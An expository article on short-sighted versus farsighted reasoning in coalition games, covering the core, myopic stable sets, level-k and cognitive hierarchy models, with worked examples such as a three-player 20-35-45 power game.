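# Short-sighted reasoning in coalition games: one-move-ahead, level-k and equilibrium models compared

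## Coalition games and the two ways in which players can be short-sighted

A coalition game is a mathematical model of people, firms or states that can do better by acting in groups than by acting alone. It belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists use coalition games to study cartels, customs unions, lobbies and party politics. They want to know which groups will form and how the members will split the gains. The answer depends partly on how the players think. A player who considers only today's gain may accept an offer that another would refuse after considering what the new partners will do tomorrow.

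### What goes into a coalition game

Game theorists call the participants players, and any group of them who act together by agreement a coalition. A coalition can have a single member; the grand coalition contains everyone. In the simplest kind of game, one number v(S), the worth of coalition S, is the total that its members can earn together and divide as they like. Take three musicians, Ann, Bo and Cy, who earn nothing alone, 60 as any duo and 120 as a trio. Those numbers are the whole game. (Where members cannot divide the total freely, because some rule fixes the shares, the analyst lists the payoffs open to S instead.)

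A coalition structure is a division of all the players into separate coalitions, such as Ann and Bo playing together while Cy plays alone. Three players can form five structures: all three together, any of the three possible pairs with the other player alone, or everyone alone. Four players can form 15 and ten can form 115,975, which is one reason to doubt that people in large groups consider every possibility.

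A single number can describe a coalition's worth only if its earnings do not depend on how outsiders organize themselves, and often they do. If two of three oil producers form a cartel and cut output, the price rises and the third producer gains without joining. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality and write the worth as v(S, π), where π is the whole coalition structure around S. Ray and Vohra (2013), in their survey *Coalition Formation*, mostly use this richer form, called the partition function. They assume that members keep an agreement once they have made it, and study only how they come to make it. Making an agreement is still a strategic matter, because a firm invited to join a cartel has to guess whether the others would go ahead without it.

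### The core, Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium

A deviation is a move by a player or coalition away from the current outcome, and it is profitable if everyone who makes it gains. The core is the set of outcomes from which no coalition has a profitable deviation. In the musicians' example, paying each musician 40 is in the core, because a duo could earn only 60 and any two musicians already receive 80 together.

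If a duo's earnings rise to 90, the core is empty. To keep every duo from leaving, the trio would have to pay each pair at least 90. Adding up the three pairs counts each musician twice, so the trio would need at least 270/2 = 135, but it has only 120. Whatever the split, some pair can earn more by leaving. Empty cores are common enough that much of *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) is a search for conditions that guarantee a stable outcome.

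Definitions of a gain differ slightly. Ray and Vohra require every member of the deviating coalition to end up strictly better off, whereas *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* (2010) requires only that at least one member gains and none loses. The two definitions can give different results only when a member is indifferent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only their own. Suppose two people earn 5 each if both sign a contract and nothing otherwise. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium. Neither signing is also one, since a lone signature changes nothing. The pair would gain by signing together, so the unsigned outcome is not in the core. Nash equilibrium does not account for such joint moves, which matters wherever an agreement needs two willing parties. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) gives this as one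 reason for looking beyond Nash equilibrium when players build networks of links.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium applies to games played in stages. It consists of strategies, meaning complete plans for every situation that could arise, that remain an equilibrium from every point of the game. An analyst finds it by reasoning back from the end. In a small example that Ray and Vohra borrow from a 1998 paper by Xue, two players start in state *a*, where each gets a payoff of 1. Only player 1 can move them to state *b*, where each gets 0, and from there only player 2 can move them to state *c*, where each gets 10. In *b*, player 2 would move to *c*, because 10 is more than 0. Player 1 can work this out and prefers 10 in *c* to 1 in *a*, so player 1 moves to *b* and player 2 then moves to *c*.

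The core, by contrast, contains both *a* and *c*. It contains *c* because nobody has a move left there, and *a* because the only move out of *a* takes player 1 from 1 to 0. Nash equilibrium does not rule out *a* either. If player 2 plans to stay in *b*, player 1 does best to remain in *a*, and if player 1 remains in *a*, player 2's plan is never carried out and so does not lower player 2's payoff. But if the game did reach *b*, player 2 would drop the plan and take the 10.

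"Equilibrium" can mean two benchmarks. The core and Nash equilibrium test a single deviation: the analyst lets one player or one coalition move, holds everyone else fixed, and compares payoffs. This makes them both static and short-sighted. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* calls the underlying attitude "myopic expectations", meaning that players judge a deviation by its immediate outcome and assume that outsiders will not regroup. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* also calls the core and related concepts myopic, because they do not allow others to respond to one deviation with another.

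The other benchmark is dynamic, with players who have full foresight and judge a move by the final outcome after all the reactions to it. When the rules fix who moves when, the analyst can compute a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When they do not, one substitute is the farsighted stable set: a set of outcomes with no farsighted path between any two of them and a farsighted path into the set from everywhere else. (A path is farsighted if everyone who makes a move along it prefers where it ends to where they stood when they moved.)

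If player 1 stays in *a*, the choice departs from the dynamic benchmark but agrees with the static one. A report that subjects "failed to reach equilibrium" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which benchmark the experimenter meant. Nash equilibrium fits awkwardly in the static pair, because when the choices are whole plans for a staged game, players can plan as far ahead as they like. But each player takes the others' plans as fixed, without asking whether the others would really carry them out.

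Neither short-sightedness nor full foresight is the better benchmark on both convenience and realism. A short-sighted player considers only the situation right after the deviation, which keeps the analysis simple. Full foresight can be very hard to compute. In the contest game of *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation*, finding the equilibrium payoffs for even a small network requires finding the roots of a high-order polynomial. The paper assumes limited foresight instead, partly for this reason.

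### Depth of reasoning and horizon

Many cases lie between players who see only the next payoff and players who see everything, and people can fall short of full reasoning in two quite different ways.

Depth of reasoning concerns what others choose at the same time. Suppose three party leaders each secretly write down the partner they want, and a pair forms if two of them name each other. A good choice depends on what the other two write, which depends on what they expect the others to write, and so on without end. Level-k models stop this reasoning after k steps. In Nagel's 1995 version, as described in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022), level-0 players choose at random. A player at any higher level believes that everybody else reasons exactly one step less, and best-responds to that belief by choosing whatever would give the highest payoff if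 it were true. In the cognitive hierarchy variant, each higher-level player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

A player's horizon is the number of successive moves they look ahead, and a short-sighted player has a horizon of one. In Xue's example, player 1 with a horizon of one compares *a* with *b* and stays. With a horizon of two, player 1 also considers *c* and moves. This requires predicting what player 2 will do, which is easy because people prefer 10 to 0, but a player with a horizon of one never makes that prediction.

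A player can have either limit without the other. A party leader might reason three steps deep about rivals when deciding whose name to write down tonight, but never consider whether the new partner will drop them next month. Research on the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the opposite case. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had people play it repeatedly with no fixed last round, and collected both their strategies for the whole repeated game and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of the subjects as level-1 or level-2. A level-1 player in this setting picks a plan that covers every future round, but reasons only shallowly about the opponent.

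In games with several stages, a player may both look only a few moves ahead and reason only a few steps about other players, which makes the two limits easy to confuse. Researchers first built level-k and cognitive hierarchy models for games in which everyone moves once and at the same time, and later extended them to staged games. In one such extension, *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), players can revise their view of an opponent's depth of reasoning as they watch the opponent's moves. Turrini (2015), in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, started from limited foresight instead. In earlier models of limited foresight, players saw only part of the game and assumed that their opponents saw the same part. Turrini's players also have a limited view, but they reason about how far the others can see and what the others believe about this. An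 analyst can therefore vary players' foresight separately from their reasoning about others.

Some papers use the word "level" for both kinds of short-sightedness. In *Stability of Networks under Level-K Farsightedness*, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014) studied networks, which are lists of which players are linked to which others. Their K is a horizon, the greatest number of successive changes to the network that players foresee. They acknowledged the clash in terms and explained that their players cannot reason beyond a certain number of moves, and do not best-respond to beliefs about anyone's strategy. The journal version, *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2019), uses the clearer term. Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, an experiment on forming links, also use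 "farsightedness of level k" to mean the length of a chain of moves.

The two meanings of "level-1" are easy to confuse. A level-1 player in the 2014 article is short-sighted and compares the present network with its immediate neighbours. A level-1 player in Nagel's sense believes that everyone else chooses at random, and may or may not look ahead. Readers have to check what the number counts before comparing results across this literature. Some work on climate treaties uses clearer terms. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a country as "farsighted till horizon τ", where a horizon of one means being short-sighted.

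Impatience is different from a lack of foresight. Ray and Vohra describe coalition formation as a process in real time and measure foresight by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff next period is worth today. Kirchsteiger and colleagues, discussing a similar model of networks, object that a discount factor doesn't separate foresight from patience. They have a point, because someone can foresee the whole chain of reactions and still prefer a payoff now, and an observer who sees only the choice could not tell that person from someone who foresaw nothing.

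### Three players with power 20, 35 and 45

A small game can show all of these differences. Three players, named 20, 35 and 45 after the power they hold, compete for a prize that only the final coalition will share. Winning takes more than half of the total power of 100, so no player can win alone at the start, but any two have enough together (55, 65 or 80).

A randomly drawn player proposes a coalition holding more than half of the power still in the game. The other members of the coalition vote in turn. The proposer counts as a yes and anyone left out counts as a no, and the proposal passes if the yes side holds more than half of the current power. If it fails, another player proposes. If it passes, players outside the coalition leave the game with nothing, and the survivors play again by the same rules. A majority is now more than half of the survivors' power, so if players with power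 20 and 35 remain, a coalition needs more than 27.5.

The game ends when the remaining players agree to stay together, when each of them has proposed without success (in which case the group stands as it is), or when only one player remains. A sole survivor takes the whole prize. Otherwise the members of the final coalition share it in proportion to power, so that each gets

share = own power / total power of the final coalition.

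When 20 and 35 finish together, for instance, player 20 receives 20/55 of the prize, or 36.4%.

| Final coalition | Total power | Share of 20 | Share of 35 | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 35 | 55 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0 |
| 20 and 45 | 65 | 30.8% | 0 | 69.2% |
| 35 and 45 | 80 | 0 | 43.75% | 56.25% |
| 20, 35 and 45 | 100 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The shares are what players receive if the game stops there, but they don't show whether it will. Suppose player 35 proposes a coalition to player 20. Player 20 can see from the table that it would get 36.4%, compared with 20% in the grand coalition. Player 20's horizon determines whether it also looks past the vote to the round in which only 20 and 35 remain and either may propose again. Player 35 has a different problem. It has to guess how 20 will vote, and that guess depends on how it thinks 20 reasons.

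## Finding the outcomes that are stable when players look one move ahead

Suppose all three players in the 20-35-45 game have a horizon of one. Player 20 accepts 35's offer because it immediately raises 20's share. To work out what happens next and where play ends, an analyst can draw the game as a set of outcomes joined by arrows. The method has four steps and works for almost any kind of coalition game.

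1. List the outcomes. An outcome records who is with whom and, where the rules do not fix the shares, what each player gets.
2. For each pair of outcomes, record which coalitions, if any, could move the game from one to the other.
3. Draw an arrow from one outcome to another if some coalition can make that move and all its members are better off immediately afterwards.
4. Find the outcomes that no arrow leaves. Then find the closed cycles: groups of outcomes in which a chain of arrows leads from each member to every other, and no arrow leads out of the group.

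An outcome that no arrow leaves counts as a closed cycle with one member. Short-sighted players who reach it stay there. In a larger closed cycle, they keep moving among its outcomes but never leave the cycle.

### The short-sighted solution of the 20-35-45 game

The six relevant outcomes are the grand coalition, the three pairs, player 35 alone and player 45 alone. Player 20 can never end up alone because it is the weaker member of any pair it joins. Six arrows connect the outcomes.

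| From | Who moves | To | Movers' shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 35 and 45 | 20 and 35 | 20 and 35 | 20% to 36.4%; 35% to 63.6% |
| 20, 35 and 45 | 20 and 45 | 20 and 45 | 20% to 30.8%; 45% to 69.2% |
| 20, 35 and 45 | 35 and 45 | 35 and 45 | 35% to 43.75%; 45% to 56.25% |
| 20 and 35 | 35 | 35 alone | 63.6% to 100% |
| 20 and 45 | 45 | 45 alone | 69.2% to 100% |
| 35 and 45 | 45 | 45 alone | 56.25% to 100% |

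Every pair gives both its members a larger share than the grand coalition does. In every pair, the stronger member holds more than half of the remaining power and can exclude the weaker, so the game ends with player 35 or player 45 holding the whole prize. Player 20 increases its share by joining a pair and then loses everything. Excluded players never return, so the diagram contains no cycles.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When members share in proportion to power, dropping anyone raises the share of everyone who remains. In a group of three or more, the players other than the weakest together hold more than half of the power, so they can drop the weakest and gain. Short-sighted players therefore keep shrinking the group until one player is left, or two of equal power.

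The arrows show where the game can end, but not how often it ends there. If the three arrows out of the grand coalition are equally likely, player 45 wins with probability two-thirds, because it is the stronger member of two of the three pairs. Suppose instead that a player drawn at random proposes the pair that gives it the largest share, and that the invited player accepts any improvement. Then 20 and 35 propose to each other, 45 proposes to 20, and player 35 wins with probability two-thirds. Player 45 is an unattractive partner because its power gives it so much of the prize.

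The diagram also omits the voting. If 20 and 35 remain and 20 proposes first, it can only propose that the two of them stop there. Player 35 has to vote no before it can propose to go on alone, and if it could not look even that far ahead, it might accept 63.6% and end the game early.

Jandoc and Juarez (2019) ran this game in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*. They expected myopic players to produce more "dictators", players who exclude everyone else. They define myopia as a tendency to choose earlier rewards over later ones, so their term includes impatience.

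### Deciding who can move

Step 2 needs the most judgement. *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments* (Demuynck, Herings and colleagues, 2019) shows that changing the list of permitted moves in the same diagram produces several familiar tests of stability.

If any group can make a joint move, the outcomes with no outgoing arrow form the core. The core suits settings where people can talk freely and act together, such as partners who leave a law firm to start their own. It is a demanding test because any coalition with a profitable deviation rules out an outcome, and ten players can form 1,023 coalitions.

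If only single players can move, the search finds Nash equilibria instead. In a coalition game, the Nash test rules out an outcome if some player would gain by going alone or joining another group, whether or not that group wants the newcomer. This is reasonable for a town or a public club, but less so for a band or a business partnership, where the members decide whom to admit. For those cases analysts use individual stability, under which a player can join a group only if no existing member would be worse off.

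Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy must split their earnings equally. Any two of them earn 60 together, but all three earn only 75. Ann and Bo play together for 30 each while Cy earns nothing. Cy would gain 25 by joining them, so the outcome is not Nash stable. But Ann and Bo would both drop to 25, so if they can refuse Cy, the outcome is individually stable. It is also in the core, because neither Ann nor Bo can get more than 30 in any group.

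When no player is ever indifferent between two coalitions, every core outcome is individually stable, because a player and a group who would all gain from joining together could profitably deviate as a coalition. But an individually stable outcome may not be in the core. If the trio earned 120 and duos earned nothing, three musicians playing alone would be individually stable, since no one could gain from a single move, but all three would gain by forming the trio.

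The usual test for networks is pairwise stability. One player can cut a link, but both players must agree to add one, and only one link changes at a time. This matches friendships and trade agreements fairly well and keeps the number of possible moves small, but it ignores plans that change several links at once. Suppose each of three villages pays 1 for every road that ends there and receives 5 if all three roads exist. With no roads, building one would cost two villages 1 each and bring them nothing, so the empty network is pairwise stable. The full network, which leaves each village with 3, is also pairwise stable. If the villages could plan all the roads together, only the full network would be stable.

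The analyst must also decide what happens to players whose partners leave. Demuynck and colleagues mostly use a rule that Hart and Kurz proposed in 1983, under which each abandoned player ends up alone. The reasoning is that an agreement lapses when any party withdraws. The choice of rule matters most when coalitions affect outsiders.

### A game in which the arrows run in a circle

Now suppose Ann prefers to play with Bo, Bo with Cy, and Cy with Ann. Each musician gets 2 from a duo with their favourite partner, 1 from a duo with the other one, and 0 from playing alone or in the trio.

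| Current duo | Ann | Bo | Cy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bo | 2 | 1 | 0 | Bo leaves to play with Cy |
| Bo and Cy | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cy leaves to play with Ann |
| Ann and Cy | 1 | 0 | 2 | Ann leaves to play with Bo |

In every duo, one member is with their second choice and can leave for their first choice, who is alone and would rather be in a duo. Starting from Ann and Bo, three such moves lead back to the same duo. From the trio or from three solo acts, any two players gain by forming a duo. Some players can therefore gain by moving away from any outcome, so the core is empty.

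Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2020), in *Stable decompositions of coalition formation games*, traced this kind of cycling to the players' preferences. They define a ring as a circular list of at least three coalitions, each with two or more members, in which everyone who belongs to two neighbouring coalitions prefers the later one. The duos Ann-Bo, Bo-Cy and Cy-Ann form a ring, because Bo prefers Bo-Cy to Ann-Bo, and so on round. Their theorem is that coalition structures can go round in a cycle if and only if the preferences contain a ring. (They assume strict preferences, no effects on outsiders, and that abandoned players end up alone.)

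A ring becomes a cycle if its coalitions form one after another while everybody else stays single. Getting a ring from a cycle takes more care, because consecutive moves in a cycle may involve coalitions with no members in common. Bonifacio and colleagues list the coalitions that form during the cycle, start with any of them, and skip ahead to the next one that shares a member with it. They repeat this until a coalition comes up a second time. The coalitions selected from its first appearance up to its second form a ring. An analyst can therefore check for cycling from preferences over coalitions, without drawing every coalition structure.

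### The myopic stable set

The core gives no prediction for the circular game, though the arrows do narrow things down: the musicians always end up in some duo. Demuynck and colleagues proposed a solution that records this. It extends to coalition games in general an idea that Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch had worked out for networks. Write f(x) for the outcome x together with every outcome that a single arrow from x reaches. In a game with finitely many outcomes, a set M is a myopic stable set if it meets three conditions:

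1. Deterrence of external deviations: no arrow leads out of M. For every x in M, f(x) ⊆ M.
2. External stability: from every outcome outside M, some chain of arrows leads into M.
3. Minimality: no smaller set meets both of the other conditions.

The three duos together meet the conditions for a myopic stable set. No arrow leads from a duo to the trio or to three solo acts, and arrows lead from both of those to duos. If one duo were dropped from the set, an arrow from another duo would point outside it. In the 20-35-45 game, the myopic stable set consists of 35 alone and 45 alone.

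The chains in the external stability condition can be long, but no player along them is aiming for the final outcome. An outcome in M doesn't have to be stable by itself, as the duos show. Players may move from one outcome in M to another, but they don't leave M.

A myopic stable set always exists. To see this in a finite game, start with the set of all outcomes, which meets the first two conditions because nothing lies outside it. If some smaller set also meets both, switch to that one, and keep going. The process must stop, because there are finitely many outcomes, and it cannot shrink to nothing, because no chain of arrows can lead into an empty set. (For infinite games Demuynck and colleagues use Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for showing that such a smallest set exists.)

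In finite games the set is also unique. Suppose there were two such sets, M and M′. From any outcome, some chain of arrows leads into M, and from there another chain leads into M′. No arrow leaves M, so the second chain ends in an outcome that belongs to both sets. The overlap of M and M′ can therefore be reached from every outcome, and no arrow leaves it. Since M and M′ are both minimal, each must equal the overlap, so they are the same set.

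A similar argument shows that in a finite game the myopic stable set M is exactly the union of the closed cycles, which is the result step 4 relies on. Suppose an outcome x in a closed cycle were outside M. Some chain would then lead from x into M without leaving the cycle. But every outcome in the cycle has a chain back to x, so a chain would lead out of M, which is impossible. M must therefore contain every closed cycle.

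The closed cycles are enough on their own, because no arrow leaves one and players who start anywhere else eventually reach one. If we merge each group of outcomes that lead to each other into a single point, the resulting diagram has no loops. Following its arrows must therefore end at a point with no way out, and that point is a closed cycle. Standard graph algorithms do this merging quickly, but the number of outcomes makes the problem hard, since ten players can form about 35 trillion different networks.

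When players can divide money freely, the game is infinite, and a chain of moves may approach M without ever reaching it. Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2019) give an example in their *Supplement to "The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments"*. Player 2 can team up with either player 1 or player 3 to earn a joint total of 1, and no other coalition earns anything. Players 1 and 3 bid against each other, which raises player 2's share. But each new partner must keep something to have a reason to move, so player 2's share can approach 1 but never reach it. Since player 2 gets everything in the core, no chain of strict gains reaches the core. The general definition therefore only requires chains that come arbitrarily close to M.

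There can also be more than one myopic stable set. In another example, a single player moves back and forth between points ever closer to 0 and points ever closer to 1, gaining each time but never reaching 0 or 1. From exactly 0 or exactly 1, the player would move to ½. Both {0, ½} and {½, 1} are then myopic stable sets. A mild continuity condition rules out such cases. It requires, roughly, that if players can gain by a certain move, players in a nearly identical situation can gain by a nearly identical move.

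A random process also describes the myopic stable set, which is useful for simulating a game. The game moves only along the arrows, and each arrow leading from the current outcome has some chance of being the next move. In a finite game, the set consists of exactly the outcomes to which this process keeps returning, whatever those chances are.

The myopic stable set always exists, but it can be vague. When three people divide a prize by majority vote, and any two can take it and split it as they like, the set contains every possible split between every pair. It rules out the grand coalition of all three but doesn't predict which two will win or how they will divide the prize. Demuynck and colleagues acknowledge that the set can be large and suggest refining it. They defend the short-sighted assumption for complicated settings, where players know little about what others can do or want.

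### Top coalitions and whether players reach a stable outcome

Some games are certain to have a stable outcome, and there is a way to recognize them without drawing any arrows. In *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001) studied games where a player's payoff depends only on who else is in their coalition. They found that the core can be empty even when preferences are simple, such as when players care only about the size of their coalition, or when each player values a coalition by adding up separate values for its members.

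A different property, the top-coalition property, does guarantee a stable outcome. A coalition S within a group of players V is a top coalition of V if each member of S likes S at least as much as any other coalition they could form using only members of V. A game has the top-coalition property if every group of players has a top coalition.

To build the stable outcome, we then find a top coalition of all the players, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining players until nobody is left. No coalition has a profitable deviation from the result. Members of the first coalition have nothing better to move to. Members of the second could only do better with someone from the first, who would not gain by moving. The same reasoning applies to each later coalition. Sönmez and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which some members of S may prefer another coalition as long as it would need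 a member of S who has no reason to leave.

The earlier example with an empty core, where duos earn 90 and the trio 120, has this property if the musicians must split their earnings equally. Each member gets 45 in a duo and 40 in the trio, so Ann and Bo are a top coalition. Cy cannot offer Bo more than 45, so the duo stays together.

A version of the 20-35-45 game that stopped after one successful vote would also have the property. With proportional shares, every player wants to be in the winning coalition with the least total power. That coalition is 20 and 35, with 55 between them, so they are each other's first choice and their pair would be stable. The actual rules break the theorem's assumption because a player's payoff depends on what happened earlier as well as on its present coalition. Player 35 alone gets nothing at the start but the whole prize once 45 has gone.

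If nobody is ever indifferent between coalitions, short-sighted players can also find the stable outcome on their own. The members of the top coalition of all players gain by forming it whenever it doesn't already exist, and they never leave it afterwards. The top coalition of the remaining players can form next, and so on, so a short chain of immediate gains leads from every structure to the stable one. Players who moved at random along the arrows would eventually reach it.

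Without the property, a stable outcome may exist but be unreachable. Suppose the trio in the circular game pays each musician t instead of 0.

| Trio pays each musician | Core | Myopic stable set |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Empty | The three duos |
| Between 1 and 2 | The trio | The trio and the three duos |
| More than 2 | The trio | The trio |

In the middle case the trio is stable, because one member of any duo that broke away would get only 1. But a duo never moves to the trio, because the member with a favourite partner would lose by it. Starting alone, the three musicians might form the trio at once and stay together, or they might form a duo and change partners forever. When the trio pays more than 2, the game has the top-coalition property. The musicians' preferences over partners still form a cycle, and they may change partners for a while, but they can now move from any duo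 to the trio.

Bonifacio and colleagues found that, when a stable structure exists, players always reach one if and only if no ring component can persist alongside the rest of a structure, protected from coalitions outside it. A ring component is a cluster of coalitions connected by rings, such that whichever compatible coalitions from the cluster are in place, another coalition in it can break them up. One of their examples has seven players, two stable structures and a closed cycle of five other structures. Players 1, 2 and 3 could escape the cycle by forming a trio, but at every point at least one of them is in a favourite pair and refuses. Marriage problems, where each couple consists of one person from each side, have no ring components, so the players can always reach a stable matching.

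Cycling may also stop because players remember who left them. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022) studies players who value someone less each time that person leaves them. The process must end if enough resentment towards one member makes a coalition worse than being alone and nobody joins such a coalition. This holds under both core deviations and individual stability. Suppose that in the circular game each departure lowers that value by 1. Bo leaves Ann for Cy, and Cy leaves Bo for Ann. Ann would normally leave Cy for Bo next, but she now values Bo at only 1, the same as Cy, so she stays and the cycle ends after two break-ups.

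When players care about how the others are grouped, they may not reach the best overall arrangement even if they all agree on what it is. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* extends the top-coalition condition to such games and shows that it still guarantees that a stable outcome exists, but not that short-sighted moves lead to one. Short-sighted moves do lead to one if each player cares first about their own coalition and only then about how the others are grouped.

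## Working out what level-k and cognitive hierarchy players choose

Short-sighted players in the arrow diagrams ignore what other players will do next. But when player 35 offers to form a pair with player 20, the value of the offer depends on what 35 does next. Level-k models give each player a guess about what others will do, based on a chain of reasoning that stops after a few steps.

A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually random choice, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level just below. An analyst works up from level 0 and needs only the choices of level k−1 to find those of level k. A Nash equilibrium is usually harder to find, because all the players' choices must be best replies to one another at the same time.

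### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard example is a contest in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. In the only Nash equilibrium, everybody picks 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everybody sees this, the average cannot exceed 66.7, so no guess above 44.4 makes sense. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to 0.

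A level-k player starts from a typical guess instead of the highest possible one. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, 22.2, and a level-3 player 14.8. The general formula is

level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k,

which gets closer to 0 as k rises but never reaches it.

A level-1 player averages some random numbers and multiplies by two thirds, without having to consider how anyone else reasons. A level-2 player must solve the level-1 player's problem before starting on their own, and a level-3 player must first solve the level-1 and level-2 problems. People may stop early because the work gets hard, or because they doubt that others will go any further. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, lean towards the second explanation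 but call the evidence inconclusive.

### Adding a mixture of levels

A level-5 player who believes that everyone else is exactly level-4 has an odd view of the world. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, players know that the others vary. The share of level-k players in the population follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = τ^k e^(−τ) / k!,

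where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The formula follows from an assumption about effort. Each extra step takes more working memory, so each level should be rarer relative to the one below it as k rises. Setting f(k)/f(k−1) = τ/k gives exactly the Poisson distribution. With τ = 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues found reasonable for many games, about 22% of players are level-0, 33% level-1, 25% level-2, 13% level-3 and the remaining 7% higher.

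A level-k player does not believe that anyone else reasons k steps or more. The player knows the true shares of the lower levels and rescales them to sum to one:

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for every level h below k.

A level-2 player with τ = 1.5 divides the level-0 share, 22.3%, and the level-1 share, 33.5%, by their total, 55.8%, and so believes that 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the best guess is two thirds of that, 26.7.

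| Player's level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy player's beliefs (level 0, 1, 2, 3) | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 100% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 40%, 60% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 28%, 41%, 31% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 24%, 36%, 27%, 13% | 22.8 |

Further steps of reasoning hardly change the cognitive hierarchy guess, which settles at about 22.3. This is also the winning number, because the average guess in a population with these shares is 33.5. Very high-level players in the cognitive hierarchy model have nearly correct beliefs, since they leave out only the few people at their own level or above. In the level-k model, beliefs become less accurate at higher levels, and a level-10 player would guess 0.9 and lose to people who had thought much less.

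The model does less well when only two people play. The lower of two numbers is always closer to two thirds of their average, so anyone who thinks at least one step should pick 0. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that at least 78% of players will do so. Camerer and colleagues report more zeros in two-player contests than in three-player ones, but far fewer than predicted.

### Should player 20 accept an offer from player 35?

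The same method works for the 20-35-45 game. The example below uses a $5 prize, as in most of Jandoc and Juarez's laboratory games. It simplifies the rules by assuming that if the first proposal fails, no one else proposes and the grand coalition shares the prize.

Player 20 receives $1.82 if a pair with player 35 lasts, nothing if 35 later excludes it, and $1.00 in the grand coalition. If the pair lasts with probability p, accepting 35's invitation pays $1.82p on average, which is more than $1.00 only if p is above about 55%. Each invitation from a stronger player has a similar threshold.

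| Invitation | Payoff if the pair lasts | Payoff in the grand coalition | Accept if the pair lasts with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 invites 20 | $1.82 | $1.00 | 55% |
| 45 invites 20 | $1.54 | $1.00 | 65% |
| 45 invites 35 | $2.19 | $1.75 | 80% |

The thresholds match the total power of each pair, because a player's share is its power divided by the pair's total in one case and by 100 in the other. (Under the full rules refusing is riskier, as 35 and 45 might form a pair next. If both choose at random, player 20's threshold for joining 35 falls to just over half.)

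The value of p depends on how player 35 thinks. Because the game has several stages, the analyst needs a level-0 rule for every decision point. The analyst can follow *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013), in which level-0 players choose at random, separately at each decision point. Higher-level players reason back from the end of the game and revise their beliefs about a rival's level when they see the rival move.

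Suppose player 20 is level-1 and has joined a random, level-0 player 35. The two may each propose once, in random order.

- If 20 goes first, it can only propose that they stay together. Player 35 accepts half the time. Otherwise 35 proposes next, and half the time it also proposes staying together. The pair lasts with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
- If 35 goes first, it proposes staying together half the time and goes on alone the other half. The pair lasts with probability 1/2.

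On average the pair lasts with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. A level-1 player 20 accepts 35's offer because 62.5% is above 55%, and refuses 45's because 62.5% is below 65%.

Once in the pair, a level-1 player 35 votes against staying together and then proposes to go on alone, which always gets it the whole $5. A level-2 player 20 expects this and refuses the pair. The table continues the calculation, with each player believing the other two are exactly one level lower.

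| Level (random level-0) | Player 20, invited by 35 | Player 20 proposes | Player 35 proposes | Player 45 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | Pair with 35 | Pair with 20 | Either pair |
| 2 | Refuses | Grand coalition | Pair with 20 | Indifferent |
| 3 and above | Refuses | Grand coalition | Pair with 20 or grand coalition | Indifferent |

If all three players are level-1 and each is equally likely to propose, player 35 ends up with the whole prize two thirds of the time. In the remaining third, player 45 proposes, the invited player refuses, and the grand coalition stands. If all three are level-2, the grand coalition always stands. A player earns the most by reasoning exactly one level ahead. For example, a level-2 player 35 who meets a level-1 player 20 takes the whole prize.

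If level-0 players are greedy instead of random, they act like the short-sighted players in the arrow diagrams, so a pair with a greedy 35 never lasts. A level-1 player 20 therefore refuses the invitation and proposes the grand coalition. When level-0 players choose at random, player 20 must be level 2 to do this.

| Level-0 rule | Chance that a level-0 player 35 keeps player 20 | Level-1 player 20 | Level-2 player 20 |
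|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | Accepts | Refuses |
| Greedy | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |

An observer who saw player 20 refuse could not tell whether it had reasoned one step, starting from a greedy rival, or two steps, starting from a random one. The acceptance in the first row also depends on the rules. If the stronger member could decide at once by a single choice, a player 35 who chose at random would keep player 20 only half the time, and a level-1 player 20 would refuse.

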